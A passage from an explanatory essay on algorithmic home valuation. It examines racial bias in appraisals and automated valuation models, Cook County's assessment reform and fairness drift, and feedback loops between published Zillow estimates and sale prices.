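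Whether to control for credit scores depends on what they represent. If residents' finances affect prices and have nothing to do with discrimination, a fair comparison has to hold them constant. But if discrimination damaged those finances, holding them constant removes part of the effect Brookings set out to measure. A scoring formula that ignores race doesn't settle this, since its scores can still differ between Black and white neighborhoods. Peter says that low socioeconomic status "certainly reflects a legacy of past racism." His result is therefore good evidence that buyers' present-day reluctance to live near Black residents doesn't account for the full 23 percent, but much weaker evidence that prices would be the same without a history of discrimination.

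*Appraised*, a later study by Howell and Korver-Glenn (2022), also found a large gap in appraisals, using data newly released by the Federal Housing Finance Agency, a mortgage regulator. Appraisers valued homes in white neighborhoods $371,000 higher than similar homes in communities of color with the same socioeconomic status, according to Planetizen's *Racial Gap in Home Appraisals Increasing* (2022). Here too, one could dispute whether the comparison controls for the right factors.

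### AVMs as a yardstick for appraisers

Several studies use AVMs to test whether human appraisers are biased. This approach is attractive for refinancing, where an owner replaces an existing mortgage, so there is no new sale price to compare with the appraisal.

In *Appraising the Appraisal* (2022), Williamson and Palim compared about 1.8 million refinancing appraisals with estimates from two AVMs belonging to their employer, Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from lenders. The table shows the results for the first AVM. An appraisal counts as high or low if it is at least 10 percent above or below the estimate.

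| Owner and neighborhood | Median gap between appraisal and AVM | High appraisals | Low appraisals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black owner, majority-white | −0.58% | 10% | 12% |
| White owner, majority-white | +0.42% | 16% | 12% |
| Black owner, majority-Black | −0.25% | 13% | 14% |
| White owner, majority-Black | +1.84% | 23% | 12% |

The clearest difference is in high appraisals, which were most common for white owners in majority-Black neighborhoods. The paper suggests that gentrification might explain some of this, and describes the results as evidence of possible bias, but not conclusive.

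The automated valuation models (AVMs) are described as "neutral benchmarks," but Fannie Mae built them from its database of more than 54 million appraisals. If appraisers undervalue every home in a neighborhood by 8 percent and a model learns from those appraisals, its estimates will also be 8 percent too low, and comparing them with the appraisals will show no bias.

The circularity can also make undervaluation look like overvaluation. Suppose a neighborhood has 90 Black-owned homes and 10 white-owned ones, all worth $300,000. Appraisers value the white-owned homes correctly and the Black-owned homes at $276,000. A model that learns the average, without knowing who owns what, estimates every home at $278,400. Appraisals of Black-owned homes are only 0.9 percent below the model's estimate, while those of white-owned homes are 7.8 percent above it. An analyst would conclude that appraisers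 were overvaluing white-owned homes, when they were undervaluing Black-owned ones.

The Fannie Mae study still provides evidence that appraisers treated the two groups of owners slightly differently, but it can't show which group's appraisals were wrong. The problem is less serious if the models rely mainly on the sale prices in appraisal reports, but those prices aren't fully independent of the appraisals either. Williamson and Palim note that buyers and sellers renegotiate more than half the time when an appraisal comes in below the agreed price.

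AEI's study, *How Common Is Appraiser Racial Bias?* (Pinto and Peter, 2021), has a different weakness, which is that it relies on an AVM that could itself be biased. It compared valuations on 243,000 refinancing loans, using the AVM to allow for differences between homes. Black owners' valuations were 0.7 percent lower than white owners' in the same neighborhood. When the study used basic house features instead of the AVM, the gap was 2.3 percent. Pinto and Peter consider the AVM unbiased because it doesn't use race, but a model can still learn a racial pattern from locations and prices.

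Their better argument compares the gap across situations. The gap was about the same on purchases (0.8 percent), where the appraiser knows the agreed price and has less room for bias, and it was 0.5 percent where a computer had replaced the appraiser. This is fairly good evidence against the claim that appraisers often mark down a refinancing owner's home by large amounts when they learn that the owner is Black. But the method compares owners within neighborhoods, so it can't detect undervaluation of a whole neighborhood. It also covers only completed loans, and a very low appraisal may stop a loan from going through. Their survey of lenders found that few borrowers challenge an appraisal, but it misses borrowers who gave up.

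Some researchers avoid AVMs. Freddie Mac's *Racial & Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2022) points out that an appraisal may fall below an AVM's estimate because the estimate is too high, so it compares appraisals with the price in the purchase contract instead. In white neighborhoods, 7.3 percent of appraisals were below that price. With features of the home, neighborhood, market and appraiser held constant, the share was 2.4 percentage points higher in Black neighborhoods and 2.9 points higher in Latino ones.

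AEI had argued that an earlier version of this gap reflected inexperienced buyers who overbid, along with differences in credit and income. Freddie Mac replied that borrowers' credit scores can stand in for race and that appraisers aren't supposed to consider those scores. Its main conclusions also held when it tested AEI's preferred measure of inexperienced buyers, the local share of government-insured loans.

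A contract price can be too high, so a low appraisal isn't always a mistake. Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues (2024), in a Federal Housing Finance Agency working paper, also used contract prices and found low appraisals at least 23 percent more likely in majority-Black neighborhoods than in those with no Black residents. The difference faded where the appraiser had worked before or where others had recently completed many appraisals. That suggests a lack of local information explains much of the difference, and an AVM has much the same problem where there are few recent sales.

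### What each remedy would do to a tax bill and a loan

People have proposed leaving race and its proxies out of the models, adding neighborhood data, equalizing errors between groups, and correcting the prices that the models learn from. These proposals would have different effects in the two invented neighborhoods. Suppose the neighborhoods have equal numbers of homes, the tax office needs $5,400 from each pair of homes, one from each neighborhood, and lenders offer 80 percent of the estimate. The table leaves out the small errors and shows the results for a home that would sell for $240,000 in the mostly Black neighborhood.

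| What the model estimates | Estimate | Tax bill | Loan | Loan as share of sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price, using location | $240,000 | $2,400 | $192,000 | 80% |
| Sale price, without location | $270,000 | $2,700 | $216,000 | 90% |
| Price if buyers ignored race | $300,000 | $2,700 | $240,000 | 100% |

Removing race from a valuation model usually changes little, because location and other data carry much of the same information. Liu reviews research that finds the same in other kinds of algorithms. Removing location as well would give every home in the example the same value. The owner in the Black neighborhood could then borrow $24,000 more but would pay $300 more in tax each year, the same kind of overcharge that Avenancio-León and Howard found.

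**Adding neighborhood data** moves the estimate back toward the sale price, which corrects the owner's tax bill by lowering it. Smith and colleagues estimate that adding Census data would make assessments less regressive with respect to neighborhood race and income, and they cite a 2018 survey in which only a third to a half of assessors used detailed location data. The more accurate estimate also limits the amount the owner can borrow to $192,000.

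If the model overvalues one group's homes on average, correcting that bias helps in the same way as better location data. If only the size of the errors differs between groups, the benefit depends on how the errors are equalized. Suppose estimates in the Black neighborhood are 15 percent too high or too low. Owners of identical homes would get tax bills of $2,040 or $2,760, and loans of $163,200 or $220,800. Better records could narrow both ranges. But an office could also equalize the errors without helping anyone, by making its estimates for the white neighborhood less accurate.

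Zhu and colleagues distinguish a property's sale price from its "true value" and urge researchers to study true value. A model of true value would let the owner borrow $48,000 more than a model of sale prices would, and it would raise the owner's tax bill by $300. The home would still sell for $240,000, so after an early default the lender would recover $184,000, given the 15 percent forced-sale discount and $20,000 in costs assumed earlier. The lender would lose $56,000 on the larger loan and $8,000 on the smaller one.

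Someone would also have to decide how large the correction should be. A 22 percent discount implies a true value of about $308,000 for the $240,000 home, while AEI's version of the analysis implies almost no change. Peter warns of the government setting "fiat home values."

For property tax, it is better to predict sale prices as accurately as possible, with good neighborhood data, because correcting the target for discrimination would tax owners on value they can't get by selling. Lending is harder, because an accurate estimate protects the lender and the borrower from an oversized loan but also passes on the effect of past discrimination. Howell and Korver-Glenn propose an appraisal method that doesn't rely on past sales, along with targeted tax credits or stimulus payments. Unlike the new method, the payments can compensate owners without asking a lender to treat a $240,000 home as $300,000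 of collateral. A public guarantee for the extra $48,000 of the loan would also let the owner borrow more, and taxpayers would bear the risk instead of the lender.

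## What happens when the market moves and the values stay fixed?

Cook County sets a home's assessed value once every three years. Prices keep changing in between, and the growing error that results is called drift. Lenders and property websites update their estimates far more often, but their models are also trained on past sales, so the estimates can lag behind the market.

The harm depends on how prices move. If every home in a county gains 20 percent, values that were exactly right become 17 percent too low, but this uniform error changes no one's tax bill where the office divides a fixed total among owners. A lender is more exposed, because if prices fall 20 percent after an AVM values a home at $300,000, an 80 percent loan of $240,000 equals the home's entire value.

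Buyers can also change what they pay for particular features. Suppose a spare bedroom used to add 8 percent to the price and, once more people work from home, adds 14 percent. A model trained on the older sales undervalues homes with a spare bedroom relative to the rest, even if average prices are flat. Raising or lowering every estimate by the same percentage can't fix this. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) reports the same problem in prediction markets. After the market changed, a model that predicted which contracts would attract trading ranked new ones little better than chance, and correcting for the overall level of trading did not improve the ranking.

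Prices can also rise faster in some neighborhoods than in others, which can make assessments fairer or less fair even if no one changes an assessed value.

### A two-neighborhood example

Suppose an office overvalues homes in a cheap neighborhood, East, by 20 percent and undervalues homes in an expensive one, West, by 10 percent. It values each East home at $180,000 and each West home at $405,000, and keeps those values for three years. If it raises $5,850 a year in tax from each pair of homes, one in East and one in West, the East owner pays $1,800 every year. The table shows the starting point and two ways the market might then move.

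| | At the start | East up 40%, West up 5% | East up 5%, West up 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, East | $150,000 | $210,000 | $157,500 |
| Market value, West | $450,000 | $472,500 | $630,000 |
| Valuation ratio, East | 1.20 | 0.86 | 1.14 |
| Valuation ratio, West | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Slope of log ratio on log price | −0.26 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Overcharge to East owner | $340 | $0 | $630 |

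The East owner's bill stays at $1,800. It is too high at first, then becomes either exactly right or much worse, depending on what buyers do. Liu calls such changes fairness drift, a term Davis and colleagues introduced in 2025 for disparities that appear after a model is in use.

If the office now installs a perfect model, the slope improves by 0.42 in the last market and not at all in the middle one. Someone who saw only the middle market might conclude the new model was useless.

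One study that Liu reviews found that Detroit's assessments became sharply regressive as home values fell faster than assessments. Another found that more frequent reassessment in Philadelphia made the property tax fairer, though not equally in every neighborhood.

### Cook County's old system and its replacement

Under Joseph Berrios, the assessor until 2018, expensive homes strongly influenced the coefficients of Cook County's township regressions, so the formulas tended to overvalue homes in poor neighborhoods. Staff then adjusted individual values by hand. According to Liu, they kept no proper statistics on how often they made these adjustments or how large they were, and the office refused freedom-of-information requests about the method.

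In July 2015 the office publicized a "State of the Art" model, developed with money from the MacArthur Foundation, as a "breakthrough," according to ProPublica. The office trained its staff to use the model, but a Chicago Tribune analysis of more than 2 million records showed that the office was not using it (Lotus 2017, *Berrios digs in during Cook County Board hearing on property assessments*). Berrios then called the model "highly unreliable." The University of Chicago Magazine's *Value judgment* reports that nobody had contacted the model's two researchers, one of them Christopher Berry, about any problems.

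The Tribune's analysis was part of "The Tax Divide," an investigation with ProPublica that began appearing in June 2017 and found that the office overvalued cheap homes and undervalued expensive ones. An independent study of the 2014 to 2016 assessments also found the system "very regressive." The overall level of assessments was about right, since the same study found that the office appeared to meet the legal requirement to assess homes at 10 percent of market value, according to The Lansing Journal's *Cook County Assessor’s Office releases Civic Consulting Alliance study* (2018).

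Berrios lost his primary in March 2018, and Fritz Kaegi took office that December. Kaegi's staff began publishing their code and data in 2019. That year they still used township-level models to revalue the northern suburbs, and in 2020 they did the same for the southern and western suburbs (the "south" below). They introduced the county-wide boosted-tree system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the south in 2023. Because the office used the same system in three different markets, the system's effect is easier to separate from the market's.

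### The effect in Chicago

Liu analyzed 176,567 sales of single-family homes from 2018 to 2022. For each region and quarter, the study estimates the slope of the log valuation ratio on the log sale price, comparing homes within the same township. A slope closer to zero means less regressivity. The method, called difference-in-differences, then compares changes in the slopes:

effect = change in Chicago's slope − change in the other regions' slopes

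The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed the slopes equally in every region. It relies on the assumption that, without the reform, Chicago's slope would have changed as the others did. The slopes had moved roughly in parallel during the preceding quarters, which supports that assumption but can't prove it.

| | Price only | Price and neighborhood race |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago's slope in 2020 | −0.362 | −0.430 |
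| Average effect of the reform | +0.186 | +0.216 |
| p-value, treating regions as the units | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| p-value, treating townships as the units | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

The reform removed about half of Chicago's regressivity. In Liu's example of a $200,000 home and a $543,000 home, the cheaper home's assessment fell by about 19 percent relative to the other's. That would save its owner roughly $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering its assessment.

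The two sets of p-values differ because every township in a region got the new system at the same time. The 38 townships therefore aren't 38 separate tests, and Liu prefers the more cautious calculation based on three regions, though three is very few for any statistical method. Liu also repeated the analysis as if each region in turn had been the one reformed. Chicago's effect was the largest, but with only three regions, this check can't produce a p-value below one in three. The timing is probably better evidence than any of the p-values, since the slope jumped in the first quarter of 2021 and stayed flatter for the two years studied.

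The average error of newly set values fell from 40.0 percent in 2018 to 28.0 percent in 2021. Some of that improvement came before the new model. In neighborhoods with enough sales to track, the values in force before the reform had an error of 39.5 percent on 2018 sales and 35.3 percent on 2021 sales, presumably because rising prices had caught up with some values that were too high. The new values reduced the error to 27.9 percent.

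The new assessor's other changes don't seem to explain the result. Kaegi's office revalued the north in 2019 and the south in 2020 without the new system, and the same method gives an effect of about zero for the north and 0.03 to 0.05 for the south.

A harder problem is that in 2021 the office also adjusted the model's output. It ranked similar homes in each township by estimated value, split them into fifths, and moved each fifth toward recent sale prices, which directly flattens the slope. The office dropped the adjustment after 2021, and Chicago's 2024 values still kept about two-thirds of the improvement, with an average error of 28.7 percent. The model and its data can evidently produce most of the improvement without the adjustment, but Liu can't determine how much of the 2021 gain came from it.

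Appeals didn't undo the gain, even though owners of expensive homes appeal more often. The two stages of appeal together changed the value of only 15 percent of the homes sold. The estimated effect was 0.219 after appeals to the assessor and 0.216 after appeals to the Board of Review, which sets the values used for tax bills.

The results on race are less certain. Before the reform, homes in neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower valuation ratios than equally priced homes elsewhere. Liu attributes this to a system that valued homes too close to their neighborhood's average, so an unusually expensive home in a cheap neighborhood got a low value. The slope on minority share was −0.415, and the reform moved it toward zero by 0.130 (p = 0.12). Assessments became less dependent on neighborhood, but for equally priced homes this meant higher relative values in minority neighborhoods.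 Smaller changes in the same direction followed three suburban revaluations, including one under the earlier system, so this result isn't specific to Chicago's reform.

### The same system in the suburbs

In the north, the new system had little to correct. The slope was already about −0.22, half as steep as Chicago's. The average error of newly set values fell only from 17.1 to 15.9 percent, and the estimated effect on the slope, between 0.03 and 0.05, was indistinguishable from zero.

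The result for the south is more surprising because assessments there had been as regressive as Chicago's. The estimated effect in the south was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.033. The table shows the south's actual assessments through two revaluations. The last column compares whole neighborhoods by their average ratios and prices.

| Values and sales | Slope within townships | Slope between neighborhoods |
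|---|---|---|
| New 2017 values, 2017 sales | −0.46 | −0.23 |
| Same values, 2020 sales | −0.38 | −0.05 |
| New 2020 values, 2020 sales | −0.36 | −0.02 |
| Same values, 2023 sales | −0.39 | +0.05 |
| New 2023 values, 2023 sales | −0.43 | −0.08 |

Between 2017 and 2022, median prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the south's neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. As in the first market of the East and West example, this lowered the valuation ratios of cheap homes even though their assessments did not change. By the time the new system arrived, cheap neighborhoods were no longer overvalued relative to expensive ones. The remaining regressivity was among homes in the same neighborhood, where luck in individual sale prices accounts for more of the slope and homes are harder for a model to tell apart.

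That explains why the 2023 revaluation could improve little, but not why the slope got slightly worse. Liu argues that it worsened because the boom in cheap neighborhoods stalled just as the office set its new values. Prices of the same homes in the cheapest fifth had risen 24 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2022, but rose only 4 percent in 2023, compared with 6 percent in the most expensive fifth. The new values were highest relative to sale prices where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, where cheap neighborhoods kept gaining on expensive ones, the same system undervalued homes where prices were rising fastest.

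This second explanation is less certain. The north's 2022 values leaned toward fast-rising neighborhoods to the same degree, so the pattern may not require a reversal as sharp as the south's. Liu also tried to explain why newly set values in the south were no more accurate in 2023 than in 2020, with an error of 26.7 percent both times. The county's intermediate predictions aren't public, so Liu built a boosted-tree model and a simpler hedonic regression from archived county data. The boosted trees did about as well as the regression or slightly better from 2019 to 2022, but in 2023 their error was 26.6 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for the regression. A flexible model may follow a recent trend more closely and so lose more accuracy when the trend ends. But the difference is small, it rests on 1,751 sales, and it disappeared when the models predicted prices on each home's sale date instead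 of January 1. The estimates for Chicago and the table above don't depend on these reconstructions.

### AVMs in booms and busts

The best public evidence from the 2006 to 2009 fall in prices concerns Zillow. *A New Measure of Housing Wealth in the Financial Accounts* (Hall, Nielsen and Sommer, 2018) used error data that Zillow had given the Federal Reserve. Weighted by home value, Zillow's average error was close to zero from 2001 to 2006, reached +5 percent in 2009 and was still about +2 percent in 2017. Zillow's estimates lagged the fall in prices, but less than homeowners' own estimates did. Total housing wealth based on homeowners' estimates peaked in 2008, two years after the total based on Zillow's.

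An average of +5 percent doesn't measure the typical error, and drift didn't cause every error in those years. Inman (2010) reported on a study of 2,045 homes sold in Arlington, Texas, in late 2006, when prices there were rising about 1 percent a year. The study found that Zillow had overvalued 40 percent of the homes by more than 10 percent.

Cook County's frozen assessments show how inaccurate values became when they were not updated during the pandemic boom. When Liu compared the existing values in the county's north with 2022 sales, the average error was 30.5 percent, compared with 15.9 percent for the new values. The old values were about equally inaccurate in cheap and expensive neighborhoods, so most of the error came from a change in the general price level, which matters far more to a lender than to a tax office.

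Commercial AVMs had fresher data. But Norm Miller, a professor of real estate finance who advised AVM companies, said in Marketplace's *Rising prices make it harder to estimate what a house is really worth* (2021) that both AVMs and appraisers make larger errors when prices move quickly in either direction. Zillow had just changed its model to "react more quickly to market trends" and reported a median error of about 7 percent for unlisted homes, almost the same as its figure for July 2025. That headline figure doesn't show whether the boom made Zillow's estimates worse. Forecasting prices months ahead is harder, and that difficulty contributed to the end of Zillow's home-buying business later that year.

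Appraisers also lagged the market. In 2021, 15 percent of appraisals came in below the contract price, up from a normal 7 to 9 percent, according to Federal Housing Finance Agency figures that Sichelman reports.

### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedy is to multiply old prices or values by a local price index. This works well when the general price level changes, but less well for other changes. *How Can We Measure the Value of a Home?* (Molloy and Nielsen, 2018) describes a Federal Reserve test of one vendor's 2014 estimates. The share of estimates within 10 percent of the sale price fell from 51 percent for homes that sold a few months later to 46 percent for homes that sold in 2016, even after the researchers adjusted the prices with a county index. The test included no estimates from a falling market.

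Indexing assessments by neighborhood can also bring back an old unfairness. In the market where East gained 40 percent and West 5 percent, the frozen values had become fair. If the office raised them by those same percentages, the ratios would return to 1.20 and 0.90. An index preserves the errors in the original values, so the office needs to estimate the values from scratch.

The index itself may be wrong because it is based only on homes that sold. In 2011 the Federal Reserve's older measure of housing wealth, which used such an index, was more than $2.7 trillion below the one based on Zillow's estimates. Hall and colleagues think the homes that sold during the bust had probably lost more value than the rest.

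Training only on recent sales avoids some of these problems but leaves less data. Suppose a neighborhood has 10 sales a year, prices rise 8 percent a year, and individual prices scatter by 20 percent around the typical value. A plain average of nine years of sales would be almost 30 percent too low. An average of the last year's sales would be only about 4 percent too low, but its standard error would be 6.3 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for the nine-year average. Cook County's model includes the sale date as a feature, so it can use old sales without treating their prices as current. But it has to learn the trend correctly, which is difficult just after the trend changes.

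Refitting more often helps up to a point. *Predicting Auction Price of Vehicle License Plate with Deep Recurrent Neural Network* (2017) found that yearly retraining reduced error by 8.6 percent compared with never retraining, while monthly retraining added much less. Even a frequently refitted model can't learn from sales that haven't happened yet. In the prediction-market study, quarterly retraining gave only modest accuracy during the market's transition and good accuracy once the training data included the new conditions.

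A lender that refits its model pays mainly for computing and testing. A tax office also has to mail notices, hear appeals and explain why bills have changed. If it waits three years to refit, assessments change by three years of market movement at once. Weilbacher (2026) reports that Cook County's cycle amplified swings in tax bills. Kaegi lost the Democratic primary to Pat Hynes in March 2026. ABC7 Chicago's *Cook County Assessor Fritz Kaegi concedes to challenger Pat Hynes* reports that Hynes blamed Kaegi for soaring bills, while Kaegi blamed the Board of Review for cutting commercial assessments. Six months before the primary, The Real Deal (2025) had reported Berry's finding that the county's assessments met industry standards of fairness for the first time in years. Homeowners' bills can rise even when assessments become fairer, if the total tax to be raised goes up or businesses pay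 less of it.

### Audits triggered by the market

Rules usually require audits on a fixed schedule or after the software changes. New York City, for example, requires a yearly bias audit of hiring algorithms, and the European Union requires a new conformity assessment when a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. Liu argues that audits timed this way can miss fairness drift. The south's slope moved by almost a fifth between 2017 and 2020, although the office had changed neither the values nor the method behind them. A single audit after each rollout would have found a large gain in Chicago and none in the suburbs.

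Liu proposes continually calculating valuation ratios for different parts of the market from new sales, and starting a full audit when the ratios diverge. This would be cheap because the sales records already exist, but Liu hasn't tested whether it works better than a fixed schedule.

Setting the threshold would be difficult. If ratios within a group of homes have a standard deviation of 25 percent, and two groups have 30 sales each, their averages must differ by about 13 percentage points before chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With 300 sales each, 4 points is enough. Small areas would therefore give late warnings or many false ones. An office that separately tested each of the 845 neighborhoods in Liu's data at the usual 5 percent level would get about 42 false alarms each time. Comparing five price tiers in each region would be more practical, though it could miss a problem confined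 to a few neighborhoods.

Results from other fields are mixed. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), on forecasting demand for computer capacity, found that retraining when a program detected drift beat monthly retraining for half the series. For one machine, monthly retraining was usually much better, possibly because the detector had missed some changes. A sensible rule for assessors would probably set a maximum interval between audits and require earlier ones when price tiers diverge. The office would also have to decide in advance how to respond to an alarm, since an audit that finds unfair values in the first year of a three-year cycle does little for owners if those values stay in force for the other two.

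## Do published estimates change the prices they are later tested against?

When a website publishes a model's values, they may influence the sale prices later used to audit the model, although such an audit assumes they had no effect. Suppose a home would sell for $300,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, but its Zestimate is $320,000. After seeing that figure, the owner asks a little more and buyers offer a little more, and the home sells for $303,000. Zillow then tests its estimate against that price and adds the sale to the data that train its next model. This feedback loop can make a model look more accurate than it is.

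Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, describe the influence with a single number, reliance, which is the share of any change in the estimate that carries over into the sale price. Leaving out luck in the individual sale:

sale price = (1 − reliance) × price without the estimate + reliance × estimate

The table applies this to the home above.

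| Reliance | Sale price | Measured error | Gap between the estimate and the price without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $300,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 15% | $303,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $310,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 100% | $320,000 | $0 | $20,000 |

As people rely more on an estimate, its measured error shrinks, but the estimate gets no closer to what buyers would have paid without it. So if a company's error rate falls from one year to the next, its model may have improved, or people may trust its estimates more.

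Computer scientists call a prediction performative if publishing it changes the outcome it predicts. Malik and Manzoor cite a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues that identifies conditions under which the resulting feedback loop settles at a stable point. For home values, stability means only that retraining no longer changes the estimates. If people relied entirely on the estimates, any estimate would be stable, however wrong.

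A lender who has to sell the home next month can reasonably treat $303,000 as its market value, since a willing buyer paid that much. But the extra $3,000 depends on what a website displays, and it could disappear with the next software update.

### A $10,000 error

Measuring reliance on published estimates is difficult because better homes have both higher estimates and higher prices. Malik and Manzoor addressed this problem by using Zillow's updates to its algorithm as a natural experiment. Zillow had valued one Boston home at $122,000 for January 1, 2020. After an update the following month, it recalculated its past estimates and valued the same home, for the same date, at $148,000. If the newer figure is more accurate, anyone who looked up the home in January saw an estimate that was much too low.

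The researchers tracked Zillow's pages for more than 750,000 homes in the Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh areas from February 2019 to March 2020. They compared homes whose estimates at listing had been too high, judged by the recalculated figures, with similar homes whose estimates had been too low. The estimates averaged 7.1 percent too high in the first group and 7.1 percent too low in the second, a gap of about 14 percent. Sale prices differed by 2.2 percent, which implies reliance of about 15 percent. This reliance estimate comes from 2,414 sales, and its standard error implies a range of roughly 7 to 24 percent. Reliance seemed to be about 50 percent for homes worth around $50,000 and 10 percent for homes worth around $500,000.

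The method assumes that the recalculated estimate retains all the correct information in the old one. If it lost some, homes with higher old estimates really were worth more, and the true reliance is below 15 percent.

To see whether sale prices in turn affect estimates, Malik and Manzoor looked at the four or five "peer" sales that Zillow displayed for each home. In three Pittsburgh-area zip codes, the average price of these peers explained about 96 percent of the variation in Zestimates. They concluded that an extra $10,000 in one home's sale price raises the estimates of about 25 similar homes by $2,000 or more each. When they compared matched homes whose peers had and hadn't changed, the implied increase was somewhat smaller, about $1,300 to $2,100 per home.

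Suppose Zillow overestimates a home's value by $10,000. If 15 percent of that error carries into the sale price, the home sells for $1,500 more than it otherwise would. The estimate for a peer home then rises by about a fifth of that, or $300. If the peer home also sells, its price is only $45 higher.

An error that all the peers share fades more slowly. If Zillow overestimates every home in a neighborhood by $10,000, they all sell for $1,500 too much, and the average that determines the next estimate is $1,500 too high instead of $300. Even so, 85 percent of the error is gone by the next estimate.

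### How reliance could grow

If reliance stays at 15 percent, the loop is a modest problem. Malik and Manzoor argue that it can grow, because people put more weight on an estimate when the website reports a smaller error. In their model, buyers and sellers weigh the estimate against their own judgment according to the accuracy of each:

reliance = own squared error ÷ (own squared error + published squared error)

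The published error comes from comparing estimates with sale prices, so it falls as reliance rises:

published squared error = (1 − reliance)² × squared error measured before publication

Suppose people's own guesses about million-dollar homes are typically off by $10,000. Before publishing its estimates, a company finds that they are typically off by $20,000. The first equation gives reliance of 20 percent. Sale prices move toward the estimates, so the measured error falls to $16,000. People see the smaller error and raise their reliance to 28 percent, which reduces the measured error again. The process settles at 50 percent reliance and a published error of $10,000. The estimates' true error is about $18,700, almost twice what the company reports.

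A more accurate model strengthens the loop. If the error before publication is about $14,100 instead of $20,000, reliance goes from 33 percent to 53 percent to 69 percent and eventually reaches 100 percent, with a published error of zero. In general, reliance reaches 100 percent unless the estimates start out at least twice as inaccurate as people's own guesses. With full reliance, sale prices would follow whatever the algorithm produced. Sellers might still benefit on average, because they would spend less time and money discovering the price, but a seller who dislikes risk could be worse off.

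Malik and Manzoor also claim that the loop increases the true error, but that claim relies on a plus sign that should be a minus, given the equation before it. The finding that the published error is too small doesn't depend on that step.

Malik and Manzoor's result on overconfidence also assumes that people take the published error at face value, that the company does not correct it, and that everyone uses the estimates. They acknowledge that if only some people use the estimates, reliance may stop well short of 100 percent. If people understood the loop, they would judge the estimate by its true error, so reliance would no longer reinforce itself, though the published error could still be too small.

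There is little sign of a move toward full reliance on published estimates. In 2019, after 13 years of published Zestimates, measured reliance was still about 15 percent. The median error for unlisted homes was also about the same in 2025 as in 2021. Malik and Manzoor cite a change in Zillow's ranges as suggestive evidence of overconfidence. After the June 2021 update, the ranges widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent of the estimate, even though the average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 percent. The earlier ranges may therefore have been too narrow, but the switch to a neural network that month could have changed them for unrelated reasons.

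### Evidence that errors fade

In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) studied the same three cities and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They recorded the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, during which Zillow updated its algorithm three times. Each update abruptly changed how much the model added for features such as an extra bathroom. Buyers' tastes presumably didn't change in the same way at the same time, so the researchers could attribute any matching jumps in prices to the estimates.

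They found that a 1 percent higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.73 percent. Once a home was listed, a 1 percent higher Zestimate raised the sale price by 0.08 percent, holding the asking price constant. The effect on sale prices is less certain. It is estimated from 1,059 sales, and without the June 2019 update it falls to 0.05 percent and is no longer statistically significant. Zillow also moved its estimates toward asking and sale prices soon after those prices became public, so estimates and prices influenced each other.

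Fu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all their estimates by an average of 20 percent. Asking and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The error faded because only part of it carries through each step in the chain. By their figures, a 20 percent error raises asking prices by about 15 percent but sale prices by only 2 percent. If the next estimates average equal numbers of asking and sale prices, the error falls to about 8 percent, and then to 3.5 percent one round later. Averaging also lets errors in the estimates for individual homes cancel out.

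The simulation probably makes errors fade too quickly. The 0.08 percent effect holds the asking price constant, so the simulation leaves out that a higher Zestimate also raises the asking price, which may raise the sale price. In the same data, sale prices were 0.94 percent higher for each 1 percent increase in the asking price. Much of that must reflect real differences between homes, but if all of it were causal, the 20 percent error would fall only to about 15 percent after one round. The error would still disappear, but much more slowly.

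The researchers also ran a test outside the simulation, using the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They identified zip codes where homes already on the market in March 2020 sold for unexpectedly high or low prices relative to their asking prices. If the loop amplified such shocks, the gap in asking prices between the two groups of zip codes should have kept growing. Asking prices for new listings were 4 to 5 percent higher in the group with unexpectedly high sale prices from May to August, but only 2 to 3 percent higher by the end of the year. The final gap has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the test is good evidence against rapid amplification but can't rule out a lasting effect of a few percent.

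### A model in which every error raises prices

Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) object in *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* that the simulation lets positive and negative errors cancel out. In their own model, both kinds of error raise prices.

An estimate that is too low or too high can raise later estimates for nearby homes. Suppose a home is worth $300,000 and the website estimates $290,000. Bidders who visit the home recognize its quality and pay $300,000. The algorithm attributes the extra $10,000 to the location and raises the neighbors' estimates. If the website instead estimates $310,000, the owner holds out for that price and gets it. A neighbor who knows the home concludes that the market has risen and asks $10,000 more for their own. After that sale, the algorithm raises the value it assigns to the location. In simulations of a city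 of about a million homes, prices rose faster when the estimates had larger errors.

The model's upward ratchet follows from its assumption that no home sells for less than its estimate. Silaghi and colleagues defend this assumption as a description of a lasting seller's market. It is clearly wrong as a general rule, since many homes in Arlington, Texas, sold for more than 10 percent below Zillow's estimate in 2006. The model also sets no limit on what buyers can afford. It may describe something that happens during a bidding frenzy, but it is weak evidence that Zestimates caused the long rise in US home prices.

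### What would settle the disagreement

Malik and Manzoor disagree with Fu and colleagues less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both expect a mistake about any one home to fade, and Malik and Manzoor's model produces no market-wide bubble. Malik and Manzoor worry that people come to trust the estimates too much. In the simulation by Fu and colleagues, trust can't grow because the effect of an estimate on prices is fixed. In the first version of their paper, from 2022, Fu and colleagues suggested that people adjust their confidence in the Zestimate after seeing how homes sell, which would work against the feedback loop.

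The two papers' measurements are also hard to reconcile, even though both used Zillow's updates in the same cities at about the same time. In Malik and Manzoor's data, asking prices differed by 1.4 percent when estimates differed by about 14 percent, or about 0.1 percent for each 1 percent. Fu and colleagues' figure is seven times as large. If it is right, either sale prices respond by much more than 15 percent or buyers negotiate away most of the increase in asking prices. The second seems unlikely because most homes sell for close to the asking price.

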